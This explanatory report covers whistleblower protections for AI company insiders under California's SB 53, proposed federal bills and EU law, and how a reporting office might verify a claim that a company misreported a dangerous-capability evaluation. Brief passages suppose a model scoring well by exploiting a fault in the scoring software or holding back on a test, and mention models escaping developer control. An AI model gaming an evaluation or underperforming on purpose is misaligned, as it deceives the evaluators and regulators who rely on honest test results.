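In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that insiders had sent another complaint to the SEC, alleging that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. If the complaint was accurate, the terms would have kept evidence from regulators as well as from the public.

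Dropping the non-disparagement terms left ordinary confidentiality agreements in place, so former staff became freer to criticise the company but no freer to show documents. Insiders who hold damning documents may therefore leave them out of their posts. Suppose one in 20 of them would publish the documents and risk a lawsuit. The other 19 would post without documents, as would every insider who has none. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95, so the lack of documents in a post such as Coxon's should hardly lower a reader's belief that they exist.

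### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them left out their names. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress concerns about risk
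2. to set up an anonymous way to report such concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
3. to let staff criticise the company publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
4. not to retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

Only the fourth commitment would let the public see documents. The other three would make more warnings public or get better evidence to a board or a regulator.

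The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection soon quoted the letter in its analysis of SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

### Dangers that break no rule

The signatories also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, but the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

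Imagine an evaluator at an AI company in San Francisco whose tests convince her that an unreleased model could help an amateur make a nerve agent. Her managers have read the logs, think she is overreacting, and plan to release the model. As far as she knows, nobody has broken a rule.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law covers employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law, but not those who report a danger to public health or safety. New York does protect reports of such dangers. There is no general federal whistleblower law for private employees, only separate laws for particular kinds of wrongdoing.

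Since 2016, federal law has let people give a trade secret to an official or a lawyer in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A colleague who saw a manager forge a test result could use this rule to take the forged file to a prosecutor. The evaluator couldn't safely rely on it to share her logs, because they might not point to a violation.

These laws therefore favour safeguard claims over capability claims, even though an official could test a capability claim directly. Legislators have reason to write them this way, because a court can compare conduct with a statute, while a judge deciding whether a lawful product is dangerous may have to choose between two experts who disagree.

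### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

It forbids these companies to punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" that results from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. It also forbids contracts that would prevent such a report. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

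- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user

The evaluator's nerve agent fits the first of these. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will use the model to poison 200 people. The threshold applies to the 200 people who would be poisoned in the disaster, not to the expected number of victims, which is 10. The statute gives no figure for how likely a "material" risk must be, so she would have to guess whether 5% is enough. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will deter people from reporting.

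If her tests had instead shown that the model could help a criminal shut down hospital networks, she might have no protection, no matter how many patients could die. LawAI reads the law as excluding cyberattacks that a person directs. This gap is strange because companies have held models back over concerns that the models could help hackers.

### Who lost protection in September 2025

If a danger breaks no law, the law protects only a "covered employee" who reports it, meaning someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths from a loss of control and model thefts that cause harm. The evaluator almost certainly qualifies. Coxon might not have, because he worked on pretraining, and his forecast about future systems would probably not have counted as a "specific" danger. LawAI thinks the definition of a covered employee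 could include much of a company's staff or only part of its safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition "unprecedented".

Earlier versions of the bill covered more people. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the July 2025 version protected employees in general and barred companies from gagging outside firms that assess catastrophic risks, as well as those firms' staff. The version of 5 September left out contractors, one of several changes that the committee says legislators made to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also describes late amendments that narrowed eligibility. Another change broadened the bill by loosening the July version's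 requirement of more than 100 victims.

An evaluator who did the same tests for an outside firm would therefore have lost her protection for reporting this danger. That matters more as companies use outside assessors more. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California enacted a framework for independent AI audits in September 2026. SB 53's own protections, however, still do not cover auditors' staff.

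### What the Attorney General would see

A covered employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The law does not protect employees who go to a newspaper or post on X.

The evaluator could presumably take her logs to the Attorney General, since the company can't enforce a contract that stops her. She may need to hand over the logs rather than just describe them, because the Attorney General's staff may have no clear way to demand them from the company. LawAI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law.

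She would do better if she could find a rule the company had broken. SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. If the company's framework says that it will not release a model with her results, or if its summary to the state misrepresents them, she has a violation to report. Any employee, not only a covered one, may report a violation, and the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million. Somebody may then be able to check her claim by comparing two documents, without having to settle how dangerous the model is.

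The public would see almost none of what employees report, because their reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other agencies, and must publish an anonymized summary every year starting in 2027. A citizen could learn, for example, that AI employees had filed twelve reports, but not what was in them.

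### The federal proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. The Senate referred the bill to committee that day, and its record of the bill shows no later version.

It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, and managers. It sets no minimum number of victims. A report would qualify if it concerned a breach of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

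The bill's wording covers disclosures about a failure to respond to such a danger, although Sayidali and colleagues describe it as protecting people who disclose the danger itself. If the evaluator wrote to a senator as soon as she finished her tests, the company could argue that it had not yet had time to respond. Her case would be much stronger if her managers had already read the logs and scheduled the release anyway. She would therefore be wise to raise the matter internally first and keep a record of the answer, which she could also give the senator as evidence.

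The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling the Washington Post in 2003 that a shortage of officers was making parks and roads less safe. In 2010 a federal appeals court said that judges should consider how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. She won her job back the following year. The evaluator's tests would meet this standard fairly well, since the model is close to release. A forecast that AI may kill everyone by 2030 describes a very serious harm, but a court would have little evidence about its likelihood.

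But Chambers had gone to a newspaper, and the AI bill does not list the press among protected recipients. The bill also protects only a "lawful act" and contains no specific immunity for copying trade secrets, so the evaluator might feel safe telling a senator what the logs contained but not handing them over. The bill would at least stop a contract from waiving her rights.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote, and in August they were still urging Congress to improve the amendment. They say it added contractors, but the original bill already includes them.

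A broader House proposal, the Great American AI Act, is a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). It would turn leading state rules against retaliation into national standards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). It would also override state laws on AI development for three years, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this could displace several laws on frontier developers. The evaluator might gain or lose, depending on whether the national rule copied California's threshold of 50 victims, adopted a lower one or left out the people California covers.

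In July Obernolte introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements but not whistleblower protections, which may have been dropped from the bill. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August a House member was seeking a September committee session on the bill.

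### The European rules

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers the widest range of people, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. LawAI notes that it also covers family members, which would matter in the Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act.

Like California's general law, the Directive protects reports of lawbreaking, so a danger that breaks no law isn't covered. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, so ignoring a danger can be a breach. The Directive also covers reasonable suspicions that a breach is very likely. If the evaluator worked in Paris, she could argue that releasing the model as it stood would break the law. Her case would be weaker if her managers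 planned to use the model only internally, because the Act mostly covers models that companies put on the European market.

She could report to her employer or to the authorities. The European AI Office, which supervises these models, has its own reporting channel. Unlike California's Attorney General, it has clear powers to demand documents and test a model. She could also go public if the authorities had not acted within three months (six in some cases), or if she reasonably believed the danger was imminent. She would not be liable for revealing a trade secret if she had reasonable grounds to think that revealing it was necessary to expose the breach. Nor would she be liable for obtaining the secret, unless she committed a separate crime in doing so.

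Of the rules compared here, only the European ones would clearly let an insider show a log to a journalist, but they would not excuse publishing instructions for making a nerve agent. Each EU country applies the Directive through its own law, so it offers little protection to someone employed in San Francisco.

| Rule | Who is covered | What qualifies | Who may receive it | What they may see | Status |
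|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | A suspected breach of law | Public authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Information about the breach | In force |
| SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical incidents | A danger from a risk to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property; a breach of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Relevant information, whatever her contract says | In force since January 2026 |
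| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a security lapse, or a poor response to a "substantial and specific danger" | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Information that she provides lawfully | Introduced in May 2025 and sent to committee; offered as a defence-bill amendment in June 2026 |
| EU Directive and AI Act | Nearly anyone with a work connection | An actual or likely breach of the AI Act | Employer, authorities, sometimes the public | Whatever is needed to expose the breach, including trade secrets | Applied to AI Act breaches from August 2026 |

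### Trade secrets and security

Companies object that whistleblower laws put their secrets at risk. A training method may have taken years and billions of dollars to develop, and an employee who copies files as evidence for a safety warning may also take the method.

The American rules protect trade secrets by limiting who may receive a report. An Attorney General, for example, does not compete with the company. SB 53 also requires the state to "strongly consider" trade secrets before passing a report on. Anthropic, which has many trade secrets of its own, supported SB 53 after legislators had narrowed it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it.

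A better objection is that copying logs creates a security risk. A log that shows a model explaining how to make a nerve agent is dangerous, and every copy gives spies and hackers another target. A state office may guard it less carefully than the company did. The evaluator could reduce this risk by telling officials which log to ask for instead of copying it. But she can do that only if the officials have the power to demand the log and she trusts the company not to delete it first. Giving the office that power would also help protect secrets, because insiders would have less need to take documents out of the company.

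### Reports made in bad faith

An employee who expects to lose her job could report a made-up danger so that her dismissal looks like retaliation. SB 53 and the federal bill require a reasonable belief, so they would not protect her if she had invented the danger. The EU Directive also requires countries to penalise people who knowingly report falsehoods.

LawAI points out that SB 53 lets a covered employee use a company's anonymous internal channel if she acts in good faith, but protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. If the evaluator was sincere but careless, and the company worked out who she was, she would have no claim under that section.

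An employer may still dismiss a whistleblower for unrelated reasons. Under SB 53, the employee must first show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule will sometimes protect an employee who does bad work, but without it honest employees would find retaliation very hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

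The penalties may be too small to deter much retaliation. California's labour commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, an amount that a company with annual revenue of $500 million brings in every eleven minutes or less. A lawsuit by the employee would be a bigger threat.

Protection will probably bring in more mistaken reports as well as more honest ones, and it makes reporting less of a sacrifice. Suppose this lowers the likelihood ratio of a bare warning from 3 to 1.5. The regulator who began at 10% would then rise to about 14% instead of 25%. But if protection also allows some insiders to bring a document, those reports would still take her to about 77%. She would have more weak reports to sort through, but also some strong ones she would otherwise never have seen.

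## How a reporting channel can test a technical claim

Legal protection lets an insider hand over evidence, but the recipient still has to work out whether her claim is true. Suppose an AI company states in a published safety report that its new model solved 4 of 50 tasks in a test of whether it can break into computer networks by itself. That is 8%, well below the 20% at which the company has promised to hold a model back. An engineer who worked on the test then writes to a government reporting office that the 4 came from an early version with a short time limit, and that the version going on sale next month solved 21.

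The engineer makes a safeguard claim, that the company published the wrong result, and a capability claim, that the model is good at hacking. Company records could prove the misreporting, but only a new test would show what the model can do. Both the engineer and the office are hypothetical, though most of the office's parts exist somewhere.

### Finding out who is writing

The office needs to know whether the person who sent the warning works at the company. It can check quickly if she gives her name, but anyone who steals its files will learn her name too. Staying anonymous is safer for her but gives the office less information to check. As a compromise, she can tell the office who she is on the condition that it keeps her identity from the company.

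The office can also test whether someone is an insider without asking for their name. AIWI does this in a survey of AI company staff by asking trivial questions that only someone who had worked at the company could answer. Such questions screen out strangers, but not a former employee with a grudge. The office could do better by asking for the internal name of the test run and comparing it with the log later.

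In Young's experiment, anonymity reduced a report's credibility most when the employee stopped answering. The office should therefore give the engineer a password to a mailbox where it can keep questioning her, the kind of two-way system that Young and colleagues support. The office would ask which version she tested, where the log is, whether she watched the run herself, and what innocent explanation there might be. For example, the company may have discarded the later result because the model had found the answers online.

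She could look into that last question before she reports anything. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) mentions Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously consult an independent expert without revealing confidential information. An expert could tell her whether a longer time limit often raises scores that much.

Precise answers make an insider's claim easier to check but also make her easier to identify. If only three people can open the log, the reporting office should never quote her words to the company.

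### Choosing among 25,000 tips

The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and paid awards to 47 people, according to figures that Beri and Baker cite. The number of awards doesn't measure how many tips were true, because awards come years after the tip and only when the penalties exceed $1 million. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips. Critics say that only 30 to 50 employees sift the tips, which would be 500 to 830 per employee a year, or two to three every working day.

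Nobody working at that pace could rerun a hacking test for each tip. An AI office would oversee fewer companies, but language models can now write thousands of detailed false reports at almost no cost. The detail in a report should therefore add little to its credibility until someone has checked part of it.

Triage shouldn't rank reports by credibility alone. With invented figures, an office could compare the harm it might prevent for each hour of work:

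| Report | Chance it is true | Harm prevented if true | Hours to check | Expected benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's misreported test | 25% | $100 million | 10 | $2.5 million |
| A signed complaint, with documents, about exaggerated advertising | 80% | $1 million | 10 | $80,000 |
| An unsigned message that a model has escaped, with no details | 0.1% | $10 billion | 200 | $50,000 |

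The advertising complaint is the most credible, but the engineer's report should come first. However, this method lets anyone push a report up the list by alleging a larger disaster. If the office valued the escape at $1 trillion, the message reporting it would go to the top. A sensible safeguard is to ask the sender for one detail that somebody could check in an hour, and to spend the other 199 hours only if that detail is correct.

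Some reports will be too weak to pursue alone. The office could hold these in escrow, recording the company, model and test for each, and open them when a second report matches. Psst, a nonprofit that supports technology workers, offers a digital safe based on a similar idea. Escrow suits a pattern of small lapses, such as a manager who keeps waiving tests, but it would be too slow for the engineer's report, because the model could be on sale long before a colleague comes forward.

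### Whether to pay for reports

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office. Two concern money: the office should pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty, and penalties should be high enough to cancel the gain from breaking the law. The rest are to:

- ban retaliation, ideally without waiting for a victim to complain
- offer witness protection to people who receive violent threats
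- accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or a website
- protect the office's own computers
- hire enough staff to process the tips
- publicise the office, including through mandatory training at companies
- build trust, for example through endorsements from officials and industry leaders
- consider offering advisers who help insiders decide whether they have reasonable cause to report

Beri and Baker's case for rewards comes mostly from outside their 30 cases, since only four of those whistleblowers used a formal process that could have paid them. They cite a review of experiments in which money made people more likely to report wrongdoing, and the SEC's success with awards of 10% to 30% of the penalty. They suggest a higher share for AI, where an insider may give up a very well-paid career. But California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, while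 Kokotajlo risked about $2 million. Matching that would take a penalty of nearly $7 million.

One objection is that rewards attract false tips. Beri and Baker reply that false tips do harm mainly when they succeed, because a company that expects punishment whatever it does has less reason to obey the law. That is a good answer if the office has enough staff to reject false tips, but Beri and Baker also report complaints that the SEC's programme does not. Another objection is that payment weakens people's moral reasons for reporting, but experiments on this have produced conflicting results.

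Rewards can also affect whom an insider tells first. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, notes that the US Justice Department credits whistleblowers only for conduct it does not already know about. That encourages employees to go to the department before telling their employer. If the engineer did so, her managers would have less chance to tamper with the log, but an honest manager would also lose the chance to correct the report that afternoon.

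An insider promised a share of any penalty also gets nothing if the danger breaks no rule. A fixed payment for a confirmed capability would cover that case. Bug bounties, which companies pay to people who find flaws in their products, are a precedent. Meta's bounties already cover some catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### Getting the log without exposing the source

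If the office asks for the log of the hacking test, the company will guess that somebody talked. If the office waits, someone may alter or delete the log.

The office could solve part of this problem by requiring companies to deposit a hash of every dangerous-capability test log as soon as the test ends. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single digit in the log would produce a different hash, but nobody can work out the log's contents from the hash, so the company gives away no secrets. The company could still delete the log, but it would then have to explain why it can't produce a file it had registered. Hashes don't help if the company never records a test.

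The office could collect logs routinely to hide which report prompted a request. Suppose the company runs 40 such tests in a quarter and the office always asks for 8 logs. An unreported test then has a 20% chance of being selected. If the office always includes reported tests, a reported test is five times as likely to be selected as an unreported one. A manager who thought there was a 10% chance that someone had reported the hacking test should raise his estimate to about 36% when he sees it on the list. If the office included reported tests only 60% of the time, he should raise his estimate only to 25%, but there would be a 40% chance that the office didn't collect the engineer's log until the next quarter.

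Because the model is a month from release, the office should probably include her test, even though this makes her easier to identify. It should tell her before it does so, because she would suffer any retaliation.

### Running the test again

Suppose the log matches its hash and shows a score of 21 out of 50 for the version about to go on sale. The engineer was then right about the record, but the model may have scored well by exploiting a fault in the scoring software, so the office still needs to test the model. The office's reviewers need the same version, the original settings, and new tasks of similar difficulty. They could work on the company's premises so that neither the model nor any attack it writes has to leave the building.

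Suppose the model solves 17 of the 50 new tasks, or 34%. With so few tasks, its true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 48%, but that whole range is above the company's 20% limit. If the published rate of 8% were right, the chance of 17 or more successes would be less than one in a million.

A low score would have been less conclusive, because the model might have held back or needed better instructions. The reviewers could then have used the mailbox to ask the engineer what her team did differently.

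The reviewers also need to have no stake in the result. Companies' own safety rules often provide for little independent checking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published rules of twelve companies, and seven got 0% for involving internal auditors. The study scored written commitments, so some companies may do more in practice.

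Outside reviewers may still depend on employees' help. In September 2026 Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators employee-level access. Soon afterwards, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Koch (2026) notes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for evaluators investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Another, Mikita Balesni, says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations.

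All three dispute OpenAI's charge that they mishandled sensitive information, and say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Koch, who leads AIWI, sides with them. Regardless of who is right, a reviewer who relies on a friendly contact can suddenly lose that contact. The hypothetical office would therefore need a legal right to access the model and a rule protecting employees who answer its questions.

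### What to conclude and whom to tell

The engineer's report needs separate findings, although managers reviewing hotline reports often consider only whether a report is "substantiated". The office can state that the published score came from a different version and that the model can solve about a third of the tasks. It may never learn whether anyone meant to mislead the public, since an editor could have copied the wrong column by mistake.

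The company in this example made the office's job easier by promising to act at 20%. Real companies seldom make such clear commitments. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies they assessed below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. With commitments that vague, an office could measure a model's abilities perfectly and still be unable to tell whether the company had broken them.

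The office may also have to act before it is sure. If the new test takes three weeks, the office could order a temporary hold once it has matched the log to its hash. The hold would lapse unless the test supported the engineer's claim. If the engineer were wrong, the company would lose at most a few weeks of sales.

The engineer and the company should both see the draft findings so they can point out mistakes. The office could then publish its conclusions without the hacking tasks. But people also need a reason to trust the office when it rejects a report and publishes nothing. An outside inspector could re-examine a random sample of rejected reports each year. If 2 out of 50 turned out to be true, an office that had rejected 1,000 would have missed about 40, though with such a small sample the real number could be from about 10 to 135.

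### Reporting systems for pilots and nuclear engineers

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no such power, took over in 1976 with its Aviation Safety Reporting System.

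A pilot writes her name on a strip attached to the report. Analysts with aviation experience can call her with questions before they return the strip, and they keep no record of her name. The FAA has agreed not to use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. NASA has received more than 2 million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. It uses the reports to send out alerts about hazards.

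So people will report their own mistakes in large numbers to someone who can't punish them. But NASA does not verify the reports, and it warns that they can't be used to measure how common a problem is. The reports are still useful without names because a confusing runway sign will mislead pilots from many airlines. If the AI office removed everything that identified the engineer's company, it would have nothing left to test. The waiver would be easier to copy, and it would help an employee who had entered the false score herself, on instructions, and would therefore be an excellent witness.

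The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a process for "differing professional opinions" to judge technical disputes one at a time. An NRC employee who disagrees with an agency position submits her reasons in writing. A small panel of people who did not work on the decision examines her reasons, and she can suggest one of the panel's members. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal.

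In July 2013 Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. A panel disagreed with him, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. The plant kept running throughout those fourteen months. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, waited much longer after objecting in 1991 to rules on cracked steam generator tubes. The agency's independent advisers did not report on his case until 2001. They found merit in some of his points but still accepted the rules.

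These two cases show that the process gives a dissenter a reasoned reply, but they can't show how often it reaches the right answer. The process may be far too slow for AI, because in fourteen months the company could have replaced the engineer's model with a stronger one. NRC staff also work for the regulator and have access to its files on the plants, while the engineer works for the company she is accusing. But an AI office could easily let the dissenter suggest a panel member, as the NRC does, which gives her some assurance that at least one reviewer understands her argument.

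### The channels AI employees have now

AI companies have their own reporting channels, but most have not published the rules. This table shows which policies were public in January 2026, according to AIWI, along with quality scores, apparently out of 10, from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

| Company | Was the policy public? | Score, November 2025 |
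|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, since October 2024 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | In part, since December 2025 | 4.7 |
| Google | No | 4.9 |
| Meta | No | 2.2 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 |

By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no clear channel at the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It considered Meta's written policy reasonable but thought the company undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records companies' own statements, which few outsiders could verify, that the staff who handle reports can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without permission.

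At OpenAI, the handling of the engineer's report might depend on how she worded it. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats an intentional breach of the company's AI safety policies as misconduct, so if she wrote that somebody had falsified the score, she might get an investigator. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. Insufficient protection against a known risk is an "AI safety concern", which gets a review that "is not considered a formal investigation". The reviewers mainly check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and the policy sets no deadline for them. A report that the model was too dangerous to release might therefore lead only to an assurance that the right people had considered the matter.

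The policy does well to offer an anonymous two-way line and to tell employees that they may go to an outside authority without informing the company. AIWI judged that the policy fully or partly addressed 8 of the group's 13 recommendations, but found no appeal process and no regular reporting on how well the system works.

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that Anthropic's published rules cover only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Reports go to the executive in charge of that framework, or to the company's president if they concern him. Someone reporting a false test score may not know whether the executive approved it. Anthropic has promised to monitor how well the channel works, and publishing the results would give its staff more reason to trust it.

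Many insiders seem not to trust such channels. AIWI's campaign page *AI Companies* quotes one who expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". At least one former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took the training on how to report. AIWI does not say how many insiders share this distrust, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity may be unusually distrustful. AIWI also cites SEC data in which 95% of retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. But a company can hardly retaliate for a report it doesn't know about, so that figure doesn't measure how risky internal reporting is.

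The European AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It lets insiders stay anonymous while they answer questions and receive updates. The Office can also test models, so it is the closest real equivalent of the imaginary office. But the tool covers only suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act, and there seem to be no public figures on how many reports the Office has received or confirmed.

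Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government institutes with staff who could rerun the engineer's test. But both were designed to work through voluntary agreements with companies, not to investigate employees' complaints. A tip could presumably influence what AISI tested next if it already had the model, but otherwise the company could refuse to provide the model. An institute could still supply technical reviewers to an office with the legal powers it lacks.

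### When another country is checking

A reporting channel could also help countries check whether others are keeping an agreement on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that staff visit inspectors, which would be manageable for an AI company but hard for a large supplier. If every employee went once a year, a company with 2,000 employees would send about 8 people each working day, and a supplier with 100,000 would have to send 400.

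The paper considers whistleblower programmes relatively ready to use, while some of its other methods need hardware that nobody has built. How well the programmes work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person who knows has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, a secret shared by 10 people has a 40% chance of coming out, and one shared by 50 has a 92% chance. A government that meant to cheat would therefore tell as few people as possible and choose the most loyal.

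The inspecting country may also want to believe a false report about its rival, as Washington wanted to believe Curveball. If a report led to a joint test of the model before anyone made an accusation, both sides would have more reason to accept the result.
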